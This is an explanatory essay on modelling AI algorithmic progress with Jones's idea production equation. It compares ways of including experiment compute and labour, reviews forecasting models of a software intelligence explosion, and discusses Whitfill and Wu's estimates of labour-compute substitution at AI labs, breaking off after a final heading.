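# Modelling AI software progress with an idea production equation that includes compute

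## The idea production equation and its terms

An idea production equation relates how fast researchers find new ideas to how much research they do and how many ideas they already have. Economists developed such equations to explain why rich countries keep getting richer. The Stanford growth economist Charles Jones wrote the version that people who study AI have adopted, which is best known for implying that steady progress usually takes an ever larger research effort. Applied to AI, the equation helps to model how quickly the methods for training AI systems improve, how many researchers and how much computing that improvement takes, and what might happen if AI systems did much of the research themselves.

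### Ideas as a special kind of input

An "idea" here means any set of instructions for getting more out of the same materials, such as a drug formula, a chip design, or a better way to train a neural network. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) built a theory of economic growth on the fact that ideas, unlike factories or engineers' time, are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves all of it available to everyone else.

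Romer's example is a firm that designs a hard disk. It spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory with 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, then with two factories and 200 workers it would have doubled every input and produced three times the original storage.

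Growth economists care about the total number of ideas because many people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, points out that a new computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the stock per person.

### From Romer's equation to Jones's

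Romer needed a rule for how the stock of ideas grows. Call the stock A, and let H stand for the skilled labour that goes into research. His rule was

dA/dt = δ H A

where dA/dt is the flow of new ideas per unit of time and δ is a constant. Divide both sides by A, and the growth rate of the stock comes out as δH. A fixed number of researchers then sustains the same percentage growth for ever, and twice as many researchers sustain twice the growth rate. Romer was candid about how much the form of the rule contributes. Unbounded growth, he wrote, is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

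Five years later Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the evidence from industrialised economies was inconsistent with the rule. Researcher numbers had risen greatly and growth had not. Later figures for the United States make the mismatch plain: Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth of productivity had held roughly level or declined. Jones kept Romer's framework and loosened the exponents:

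dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

Dividing by A gives the same equation as a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β), with β = 1 − φ

The two forms are equivalent, and Jones (2021) says in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that he has switched between them in his own papers.

- A is the stock of ideas.
- R is research effort. In the simplest models it is just the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets the units.
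- λ, the duplication parameter, is the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas from 1% more research effort. It falls below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, an effect that economists call "stepping on toes".
- φ, the spillover parameter, is the percentage change in the flow of new ideas when the stock is 1% larger and effort stays the same. It is positive when past ideas help researchers to find new ones ("standing on shoulders") and negative when past researchers have already taken the easy finds ("fishing out").
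- β, the depletion parameter, is the percentage fall in the growth rate of A, at fixed effort, when A is 1% higher.

Romer's rule is the special case in which λ and φ both equal 1, so that β is zero.

### Why growth fades even when past ideas help

A positive φ is not enough on its own to sustain the growth rate of ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that λ and β are both 0.6, which makes φ equal to 0.4. With the same researchers, a larger stock of ideas then brings a larger flow of new ones. But the flow rises less than proportionally with the stock, so if research effort stays constant, the growth rate falls as the stock grows.

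| Stock of ideas (start = 1) | Flow of new ideas (start = 1) | Growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 0.016 |

The researchers become more productive at every step, measured by the number of ideas they add in a year. But the growth rate is that number divided by the stock of existing ideas, and the stock has grown faster. Similarly, if a savings account's balance rises tenfold while its yearly interest payment rises two and a half times, the interest rate falls even though the payments have grown.

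With constant effort, the flow grows in proportion to the stock only if φ is exactly 1, which makes the growth rate constant. The growth rate rises if φ is above 1 and falls toward zero if φ is below 1. In the illustrative case, progress at constant effort never stops, but each doubling of A takes about 1.5 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about 42 years.

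The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" has drawn an objection because it hides this distinction. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. It argues that doubling the density of today's computer chips adds enormously more transistors than doubling it did in the early 1970s, so it should be no surprise that it takes more people. The objection is fair to the wording but doesn't affect the equation, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Ideas measured in absolute steps may be getting easier to find even as proportional improvements get harder.

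If growth fades at constant effort, steady growth needs rising effort. In the illustrative case, research effort has to double every time A doubles. Jones calls this kind of theory "semi-endogenous". Growth is endogenous because it comes from research done by people inside the model. But its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort can grow, which in a whole economy comes down to population growth, and the model takes population growth as given. In Romer's model, where β is zero, a permanent research subsidy raises the growth rate permanently. With β above zero, the subsidy still leaves the economy with more ideas than it would otherwise have had, but the growth rate gradually returns to its previous level.

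The drift can take a very long time. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% yearly growth in American income per person since the 1950s. Most of the rest came from things that cannot rise forever, such as years of schooling and the share of the population that works in research.

### Moore's law

National economies are an imperfect test of the equation because a country can assign additional researchers to additional products. Research productivity might then be unchanged for each product even though it appears to decline in the national totals. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single technologies. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

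Bloom, Jones and colleagues took chip density to have grown at a steady 35% a year from 1971. They measured research input by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Under Romer's rule, chip density should have been growing 18 times as fast by the end, but its growth rate was the same. Growth per researcher had therefore fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The summary of the published version (2020) likewise reports that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

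The measured fall in research productivity depends on whose spending is counted. A narrow count, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives an 8-fold fall. A broader count gives 26-fold. Intel's spending alone gives 347-fold, mostly because one firm represents the industry poorly (Intel accounted for 0.4% of the measured total in 1971). Every version shows a large decline. The most damaging error would be a systematic undercount of research in the early years, which Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid by including once-important firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

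Jones converts the figures for Moore's law into a β of about 0.2, which puts φ at about 0.8. Past ideas helped chip engineers nearly as much as in Romer's rule, but the industry still needed 18 times the effort. Effort rose this much despite the small β because A grew so much. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density about three million times, and three million raised to the power 0.2 is about 20.

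Diminishing returns look steeper in other fields. For the American economy, Jones puts β at roughly 3, assuming that λ is 1. This makes φ about −2, so each researcher produces fewer new ideas even in absolute terms as the stock of ideas grows. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7. Estimates for machine learning also put φ below 1, though they are based on much shorter records.

### What A and R mean for AI

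*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from Jones's equation to study how AI systems might speed up their own development. In the paper, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Compute is the amount of calculation a job takes. If a model needed 900 units of compute to reach a certain test score last year, and better methods reach the same score with 300 units this year, then A has tripled, even if the hardware is the same.

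Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a real example. Between 2019 and 2026, the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, so on this measure A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. They treat this figure as a simple stand-in for A. A fuller measure would also count what models can do beyond predicting text and account for methods whose benefit depends on the size of the training run.

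Algorithmic efficiency suits the role of A because training methods are nonrival. Once someone finds a method, every later training run with access to it can use it. Compute is rival, like Romer's factory, and an AI developer has three competing uses for it.

- Training compute (T) goes into the final training run of a model. Together with A, it determines how capable the model is.
- Experiment compute (E) goes into trial runs and tests, through which researchers learn whether a new method works.
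- Inference compute for research (K) runs finished AI systems that do research work, such as writing the code for an experiment.

An hour of chip time can go to experiments, inference for research, or training, but only to one of them. Only the first two help produce new ideas directly. Training turns existing ideas into a product, although a better product may later do research.

The division matters because final training runs account for less of AI spending than many people assume. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. Experiments here include any training that did not directly shape a released product. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference compute for research.

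### What is different about AI research

Romer left equipment out of research. In his model, researchers make new designs from skill and existing knowledge, and he called this an extreme version of the plausible claim that research relies heavily on both. Bloom and colleagues counted spending on laboratories and materials, but converted it all into an equivalent number of researchers by dividing by a wage. Because the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not, doing this with an AI developer's budget would understate how much its research inputs have grown. It would also hide whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Compute therefore needs to enter R separately from research labour (L).

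Better AI systems can also add to research labour itself. Most technologies help a little with their own improvement, as when engineers use computers to design computers. Jones's equation puts all such help into the exponent φ and treats the number of researchers as set outside the equation. With AI, a rise in A affects the flow of new ideas both through φ, because past ideas help or hinder whoever is doing the research, and through R, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers.

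Cunningham and colleagues show that the effects of past ideas and extra AI labour on the flow of new ideas add together. Growth in A speeds up without more human labour or compute if a 1% rise in A raises that flow by more than 1% in total. With the illustrative φ of 0.4, past ideas contribute 0.4%, so the extra AI labour would have to contribute more than 0.6%.

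## Ways to put experiment compute into the equation

Anyone who applies Jones's equation to AI has to decide how experiment compute (E) and research labour (L) combine to make research effort (R). People who model AI progress have proposed at least seven ways to do this.

One way to compare these options is to ask how much faster new ideas would arrive if a lab's experiment compute doubled while its researchers and stock of ideas stayed the same. For illustration, λ and β are both 0.6 (so φ is 0.4), and labour has an exponent s of 1/3 wherever labour and compute both count.

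### Labour only

The simplest choice leaves compute out:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

If the equation has no separate term for experiment compute, doubling compute doesn't change the predicted rate of new ideas. The constant δ includes any contribution from compute, which is reasonable only if researchers always have about as much compute as they need.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for technology as a whole. It assumes that AI systems supply a fast-growing number of researchers, and calculates that the level of technology would be about 50 times higher after a decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. A result that large depends on the extra researchers having enough laboratories. The paper argues that an enormous influx of cognitive labour could produce major theoretical progress even in fields that rely heavily on physical experiments.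 This argument is probably weaker for machine learning, where a theoretical case for a new training method counts for little until somebody trains a model with it.

Some models include compute but treat it as a source of labour. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), chips contribute to research by running AI researchers, which do a share of the research tasks while humans do the rest. Better technology raises the amount of AI research that each chip supplies and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper calls this treatment of compute an important deviation from the standard view. It notes that other economists have experiments in mind when they write about compute, and leaves a model with all of compute's roles to future research. Its own model has inference compute for research (K) but no experiment compute (E).

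If the equation leaves out E, δ stops being constant when compute grows. Suppose compute has an exponent of 0.4 and a lab's experiment compute triples every year. Then δ rises by about 55% a year, and anyone fitting the labour-only equation to the lab's history will credit the gain to its researchers or its past ideas. The error does not distort an account of the past if labour and compute have always grown in step, but it badly distorts a forecast in which AI systems multiply the labour and the number of chips stays the same.

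### Experiment compute only

The opposite choice drops the researchers:

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^φ

Doubling experiment compute now raises the rate of new ideas by about 52%, since 2^0.6 is 1.52. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this equation to forecast how a slowdown in compute spending would affect the trend in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate.

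They treat compute as the only input because compute, rather than labour, is plausibly the main bottleneck in AI research, and because this assumption makes the mathematics much simpler. The long-run growth of A is then a fixed multiple of the growth of E. If experiment compute and training compute also grow together, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the task length.

Taken literally, the equation implies that doubling or halving a lab's research staff would not affect progress. Whitfill and colleagues treat it as an approximation. They acknowledge that it rules out a software intelligence explosion (accelerating progress from better software alone) by assumption, because if labour never limits progress, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers cannot speed it up. They say their model holds only until such an explosion starts, if one does. The equation is therefore useful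 for studying compute slowdowns, but not for determining whether AI labour could set off an explosion.

### A Cobb-Douglas mix

Most people who want both inputs start with the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = E^(1−s) L^s

dA/dt = δ (E^(1−s) L^s)^λ A^φ

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls Cobb-Douglas the simplest economic model for predicting output that needs more than one input (METR 2026). METR itself uses it to split research output into code and everything else. With labour and compute as the inputs, one per cent more labour raises research effort by s per cent, and one per cent more compute raises it by 1−s per cent. The exponents, s and 1−s, sum to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles effort.

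In the illustrative case, doubling experiment compute multiplies effort by 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Raising this to the duplication parameter, 0.6, gives 1.32, so new ideas arrive about 32% faster. Doubling the number of researchers instead makes them arrive about 15% faster, and doubling both makes them arrive 52% faster for any value of s.

Cobb-Douglas is popular partly because researchers can, in principle, calculate s from a lab's accounts. Cunningham and colleagues show that a lab trying to get as much research as possible for its money shifts spending between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. Each input's share of spending then equals its exponent, so if a third of the research budget goes to staff and the rest to experiments, s is 1/3. If labs misjudge what their inputs are worth, as they may, the shares reflect only what the labs believe.

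The available figures differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Whitfill and colleagues, in an appendix that adds labour to their equation, take the labour exponent at OpenAI to be about 0.67. Raising the labour exponent from 1/3 to 0.67 in the illustrative case cuts the gain from doubling experiment compute from 32% to about 15%.

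That appendix also estimates how much the compute-only shortcut distorts the forecast. With labour included, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the task length by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simpler model. The gap is small partly because the same compute growth also scales up training runs directly, and partly because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. Labour therefore accounts for little of the growth, even though it has the larger exponent in research.

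*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the AI research group Forethought, uses a Cobb-Douglas model to estimate how much faster software would improve once AI systems could do AI research. Its median estimate is 8 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32 times. The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters far more here, because labour changes enormously while compute does not. Under Cobb-Douglas, more labour always adds some research effort, however few chips there are. In the illustrative case, 100 times the labour gives 4.6 times the effort, and a million times the labour gives 100 times the effort. Many researchers doubt that extra labour could raise effort that much with only today's chips.

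### Separate exponents

A modeller may suspect that people and experiments duplicate each other's work to different degrees. Ten researchers chasing one idea waste most of their time, while ten runs of one method with different settings may all be informative. The natural way to write this gives each input its own exponent:

dA/dt = δ E^a L^b A^φ

This equation is equivalent to the Cobb-Douglas mix, though it looks more flexible. Setting λ = a + b and s = b/(a + b) turns one into the other. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.2, doubling compute gives the same 32% as before. Cunningham and colleagues make the point more generally. They assume that research effort doubles if all its inputs double, and argue that this loses no generality because R is an index with no natural units and the exponent on R absorbs any difference.

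The separate form makes it easier to see what each kind of evidence can settle. Spending shares give the ratio of a to b, but estimating a + b requires data on how fast ideas arrived as inputs grew. The sum could exceed 1 if larger experiments let researchers find ideas that small ones never reveal, in which case doubling both inputs would more than double the flow of ideas.

Separate exponents matter when the mix is not Cobb-Douglas. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes them in a more general formula of the following kind.

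### A CES mix

Under Cobb-Douglas, labour and compute replace each other with one fixed degree of ease. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function makes that ease a parameter:

R = [(1−s) E^((σ−1)/σ) + s L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

The new parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a lab responds by using more compute per researcher to do the same research. If its ratio of compute to researchers rises by 2%, σ is 2. If the ratio rises by only 0.5%, because it is hard to replace researchers with compute, σ is 0.5. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas and s is again an exponent, but for other values of σ, s is a weight.

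Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, in which case a lab can raise effort without limit by adding more of just one input. They call them complements when σ is below 1, in which case the scarce input limits how far effort can rise. At σ = 0 the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

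The next table gives the illustrative case for three values of σ, starting from one unit of each input.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | New ideas after doubling E | New ideas after multiplying E by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% faster | 1.9 times as fast |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32% faster | 6.3 times as fast |
| 2 | 34% faster | 10.3 times as fast |

The choice of σ hardly matters when compute doubles, but it matters more than any other assumption in the equation when compute increases a hundredfold. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase gives nearly all the possible gain, since even unlimited compute would bring ideas only 1.93 times as fast without more researchers. Data on modest changes in a lab's inputs will therefore help little with the extreme cases that people most want to forecast.

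Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put a CES function inside Jones's equation and give arguments for and against labour being able to substitute for compute. Labour can substitute because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose them better, and work out problems on small runs first. But someone eventually has to test an idea, and the decisive tests use a lot of compute. Both arguments are sound within limits, but they concern different stages of research. The first may hold for small increases in labour and the second for large ones, and a constant elasticity of substitution σ cannot capture that change.

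Because there is no good estimate of σ for AI research, people borrow estimates from other fields. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. CES functions are often written with ρ = (σ−1)/σ instead of σ, and a σ of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research has the same value, extra labour could speed up software progress by at most about 6 times. Giving each input a weight of one half reproduces that figure (0.5^(1/−0.4) ≈ 5.7). Putting two-thirds of the weight on compute, as in the illustrative case, lowers the ceiling on effort to about 2.8. The limit depends on both σ and the weights, and an estimate from manufacturing is weak evidence about either.

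### How a CES function fits inside Jones's equation

A CES function and Jones's equation can be used together, though people sometimes present them as rival models. A CES function gives the research effort, R, that chips and researchers produce in a single period, such as a month. It contains no stock of ideas, so by itself it has no implications for whether progress will be faster or slower next year. Jones's equation describes change over time but takes R as an input.

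The CES function can be substituted for R in Jones's equation. In each period, the CES function combines E and L into R, and Jones's equation uses R and the current A to calculate the flow of new ideas. These ideas add to A, so the next period starts from a larger stock.

If compute is fixed, σ is 0.5, and a lab already has so many AI researchers that more of them add almost nothing, the CES function gives a research effort that no longer rises. This ceiling on effort does not cap the stock of ideas, because constant effort keeps adding to it, even if the stock's growth rate falls.

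Nesting the functions also assumes that all inputs interact with existing ideas in the same way, as Cunningham and colleagues note about their own model, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single measure of effort. Past ideas may make research easier or harder overall, but they can't make chips more productive relative to people. Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows the right function for combining the inputs, because it depends on how much intelligence adds to research and on how AI systems differ from humans. They suggest measuring directly how strongly the flow of ideas responds to more capable AI, without specifying the full function. This works near the present, where the measurement applies, but gives no guidance far from it.

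### Compute as a number of frontier experiments

All the versions so far count compute in raw units, so a lab with ten times the chips can do ten times the experiments. This leaves out the growth of the models being improved. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers who want to be sure it works at scale have to test it near the size of the largest current training run. As the largest runs grow, each test takes more compute.

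Whitfill and Wu offer a second version that divides experiment compute by training compute (T):

dA/dt = δ F(xE/T, L)^λ A^φ

F is the same CES function, and E/T is the number of full-size training runs that the experiment compute would be enough for. Experiments took an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which makes E/T equal to 9. The factor x accounts for smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from a run one thousandth the size, x is 1,000, and the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments.

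Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed x doesn't affect how the model behaves, because it multiplies the count by the same amount every year. But x would matter if it rose over time. AI researchers would raise it if they were better than humans at predicting large-scale results from small runs, and this would loosen the bottleneck without more chips.

With a Cobb-Douglas mix for F, doubling experiment compute in the illustrative case still speeds up new ideas by 32% if T stays fixed. If the lab also doubles the size of its training run, the gain is 0%. This fits AI researchers' common complaint that they are always short of compute, no matter how fast their employers buy more.

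The same equation implies that doubling the training run while holding the experiment budget fixed slows new ideas by about 24%, since each experiment now counts for half as much. Some slowdown is plausible, because a lab must now check its methods at a larger size. But researchers don't have to test everything near the frontier, and a trick for storing data more efficiently doesn't become harder to test because another team is training a bigger model. Dividing by the whole of T assumes that every idea takes as much compute to test as the most scale-sensitive one, while not dividing at all assumes that no idea takes more compute to test than it used to. The truth probably lies between the two. The choice matters because Whitfill and Wu's data point to substitutes under the raw-compute version and to complements under this one.

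### Compute stretched by better algorithms

Better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper. If a new method trains a model to the same performance with half the compute, researchers who experiment on models of that performance can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Multiplying experiment compute by algorithmic efficiency captures this:

dA/dt = δ F(A·E, L)^λ A^φ

Doubling E still gives 32% at once under Cobb-Douglas. What changes is the effect of past ideas, which now help in a second way. Writing out the exponents shows how much:

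dA/dt = δ E^(λ(1−s)) L^(λs) A^(φ + λ(1−s))

The exponent on A rises from φ to φ + λ(1−s), or from 0.4 to 0.8 in the illustrative case. With constant labour and chips, each doubling of A then takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, instead of 1.5 times.

Under Cobb-Douglas, multiplying experiment compute E by A, to reflect that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, has the same effect as raising the spillover parameter φ. An estimate of φ from past progress that uses physical compute as the input therefore already includes this benefit, and multiplying E by A as well would count it twice. Under a CES function with σ ≠ 1, the two are no longer equivalent. Multiplying E by A then eases a shortage of chips in particular, which a larger φ cannot do. This makes a fixed stock of chips less able to hold back progress, and it breaks the assumption that past ideas help every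 input equally.

The strongest reason to doubt this version is that labs don't usually keep experimenting on models of the same performance. When a method doubles efficiency, they tend to use the saved compute to train a better model. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithmic progress then leaves the number of frontier experiments unchanged, because it raises the effective size of the experiments and of the frontier run in the same proportion, so A cancels out of the ratio. A lab could avoid this by using each gain to reach the same performance with less compute, but it is uncertain how much it would learn about better models that way, and for how long.

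Using a single A for both training and inference efficiency may also overstate how many experiments a given amount of compute can support. More efficient training helps experiments that train models, and more efficient inference helps automated researchers that write code, but methods that improve one need not improve the other.

The illustrative values bring out what separates the versions. Each figure is the immediate rise in the rate of new ideas.

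| Version | Double E | Double E and T | Double L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Experiment compute only | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| Cobb-Douglas, or separate exponents of 0.4 and 0.2 | 32% | 32% | 15% |
| CES with σ = 0.5 | 28% | 28% | 12% |
| Compute per frontier run, in a Cobb-Douglas mix | 32% | 0% | 15% |
| Compute times A, in a Cobb-Douglas mix | 32% | 32% | 15% |

### How three forecasting models place compute

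Large forecasting models have to commit themselves on all of this, and three well-known ones do so differently.

The research institute Epoch AI built a model of how AI automation might affect the world economy, described in *GATE* (2025). Its equation for software is Jones's, with money as the only input:

(dS/dt)/S = θ I^λ S^(−φ)

S is software efficiency, which corresponds to A, and I is spending on software research in dollars. (GATE's φ appears with a minus sign, so it corresponds to β here.) GATE models hardware with an equation of the same form. It divides compute between training and inference and has no separate term for experiments, so I includes any spending on them. Epoch AI uses total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and because it expects spending to become a better measure as AI takes over more of the research. Users who believe that human researchers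 are the bottleneck can lower λ.

Dollars are easier to count than experiments, and a GATE user can model a doubling of spending. But the software equation can't represent twice as many researchers working with the same chips, which is the kind of case the other versions try to address. The equation also treats a research dollar as equally useful in every year, although hardware progress lets the same dollar buy more experiments each year.

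Davidson's own model appeared earlier, in a 2023 report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might go from automating some work to automating nearly all of it. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three CES functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for the efficiency of the software running on it. Better software therefore directly raises an input to software research, as it does when compute is multiplied by A. The model is also an example of the nesting, since its CES functions give the output of one time step, which determines how much capital, compute and automation the next step starts with.

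The December 2025 post that launched the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* says that experiment compute and the compute that runs automated researchers help determine the inputs to research in both Davidson's model and GATE. That is a fair summary of Davidson's model, but the only research input in GATE's published software equation is dollars spent.

The project's own model is the most detailed of the three. It assigns fixed shares of a lab's compute to training, experiments and AI coders. Human and AI coders together produce coding labour, which the model raises to the power 0.5 because coders working in parallel get in one another's way. Experiment compute has its own exponent of 0.65. A CES function then combines the two into "experiment throughput", roughly the amount of useful experimenting a lab gets done. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, or a σ of about 0.87, so labour and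 compute are mild complements. METR's note of July 2026 describes the project's treatment of labour and compute as similar to Cobb-Douglas, which is accurate for moderate changes in the inputs. The two differ for very large changes, because any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on throughput when only one input grows.

The model then multiplies throughput by "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, to get the research effort that goes into Jones's equation. Coding labour is inside the CES function, so a shortage of chips limits how much extra labour can add. Taste multiplies the function's output, so a lab whose AI systems choose experiments twice as well gets twice the research effort from the same chips, with no ceiling from the CES function. One of the model's hardest assumptions to check is that better judgement can make up for missing experiments to that extent. The throughput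 parameters are also based largely on guesses about what human researchers would do with, say, ten times the compute.

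## Testing the placements on data from AI labs

The choice between these equations depends largely on how easily AI labs can replace compute with researchers. Whitfill and Wu published what they call a first empirical estimate of this elasticity of substitution (σ), using yearly figures between 2014 and 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labour and compute came out as strong substitutes when Whitfill and Wu counted experiment compute in raw units, but as almost perfect complements when they counted it in frontier-sized experiments.

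### How purchases reveal the elasticity

When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab's purchases show how readily it replaces people with compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that each lab buys the cheapest mix that produces the research effort it wants. With a CES function, this gives

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line is σ.

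The method doesn't require a measure of algorithmic efficiency, because A, λ and β affect how much research a lab gets from its effort but not the cheapest way to produce that effort. Each lab also has its own constant, so lasting differences between labs such as DeepMind and DeepSeek don't affect the slope.

If what matters is the number of frontier-sized experiments, the lab's real price is the cost of one such experiment, which rises with the size of its training runs (T). The equation becomes

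ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

### Where the figures come from

Labs publish little of this, so Whitfill and Wu had to construct most of it.

- **Labour** is each lab's headcount from the data provider PitchBook. It includes operations and product staff, which does no harm if researchers stayed a constant share of the total.
- **Training compute** is the sum for all of a lab's models in Epoch AI's list of notable models. If a lab released no major model in a year, they reused the previous year's figure.
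- **Experiment compute** is one-third of training compute for every lab in every year. The ratio comes from a report in The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's spending in 2024.
- **Wages** come from the accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), with total staff costs divided by headcount. Job postings, salary websites and news reports fill the gaps.
- **Compute prices** are rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using, converted into a price per calculation.

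Whitfill and Wu call experiment compute their coarsest variable. The 90% estimate for OpenAI makes experiment compute nine times training compute, which is 27 times the ratio they use. If that gap was the same every year, it only shifts the constant and doesn't affect σ. But the estimate of σ is wrong if the true ratio of experiment to training compute changed as compute got cheaper.

### Two answers from one set of figures

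The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data and method | Raw compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All labs and years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
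| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu also report larger standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, that allow for the uncertainty in their data. Even with these, the 95% ranges for the main estimates are about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier-sized experiments, so they do not overlap.

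Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. That is true of the frontier column, but the raw column is less robust. With data from 2020 onwards, the error is too large to rule out a σ of 1. With the different calculation of compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, which is close to Cobb-Douglas and, if anything, suggests complements. So the evidence that labour can easily replace raw compute depends on how one calculates compute prices.

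### Why the definition reverses the answer

For example, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a lab responds by buying a hundred times as much experiment compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold, the square of the tenfold price change, so σ is 2.

Now suppose the lab's training runs have also grown a thousandfold. The cost of a frontier-sized experiment relative to the cost of a researcher has risen a hundredfold, but the number of such experiments per researcher has fallen only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

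The lab bought the same things in both cases, and its spending on compute rose tenfold relative to its spending on staff. If experiments became cheaper, the lab responded by buying many more of them, which suggests that experiments can replace people. If experiments became more expensive, the lab kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that people cannot replace experiments. We cannot tell from the purchases alone which description is right.

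Whitfill and Wu see merit in both definitions. The raw count has better data behind it. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, which instead falls from 2.58 to about zero. This is weaker evidence for the frontier count than it seems, because they set experiment compute at a third of training compute, so any error in the training figures enters both sides of the equation. Training compute can then account for variation that is actually due to prices, even if the raw count is correct.

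The same assumption causes a deeper problem for the frontier estimate. It fixes the ratio of experiment to training compute at one-third throughout the data, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. Only headcount can respond to prices, and it barely did once the regression accounted for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

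Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion tend to defend the frontier count, because it makes a fixed stock of chips a hard limit. Davidson rejects it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He argues that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

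That argument uses a world total, but a lab's progress may depend on how many tests it can run itself. A lab that uses ten times as much compute for both training and experiments can run the same number of tests at a thousandth of frontier size as before. Settling this would require a history of each lab's ratio of experiment compute to training compute, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

The disagreement has carried over into policy writing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude that the limited data point against a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether experiments do. They cite only Whitfill and Wu's data for this, so their conclusion is no firmer than the frontier estimate.

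### Problems with both estimates

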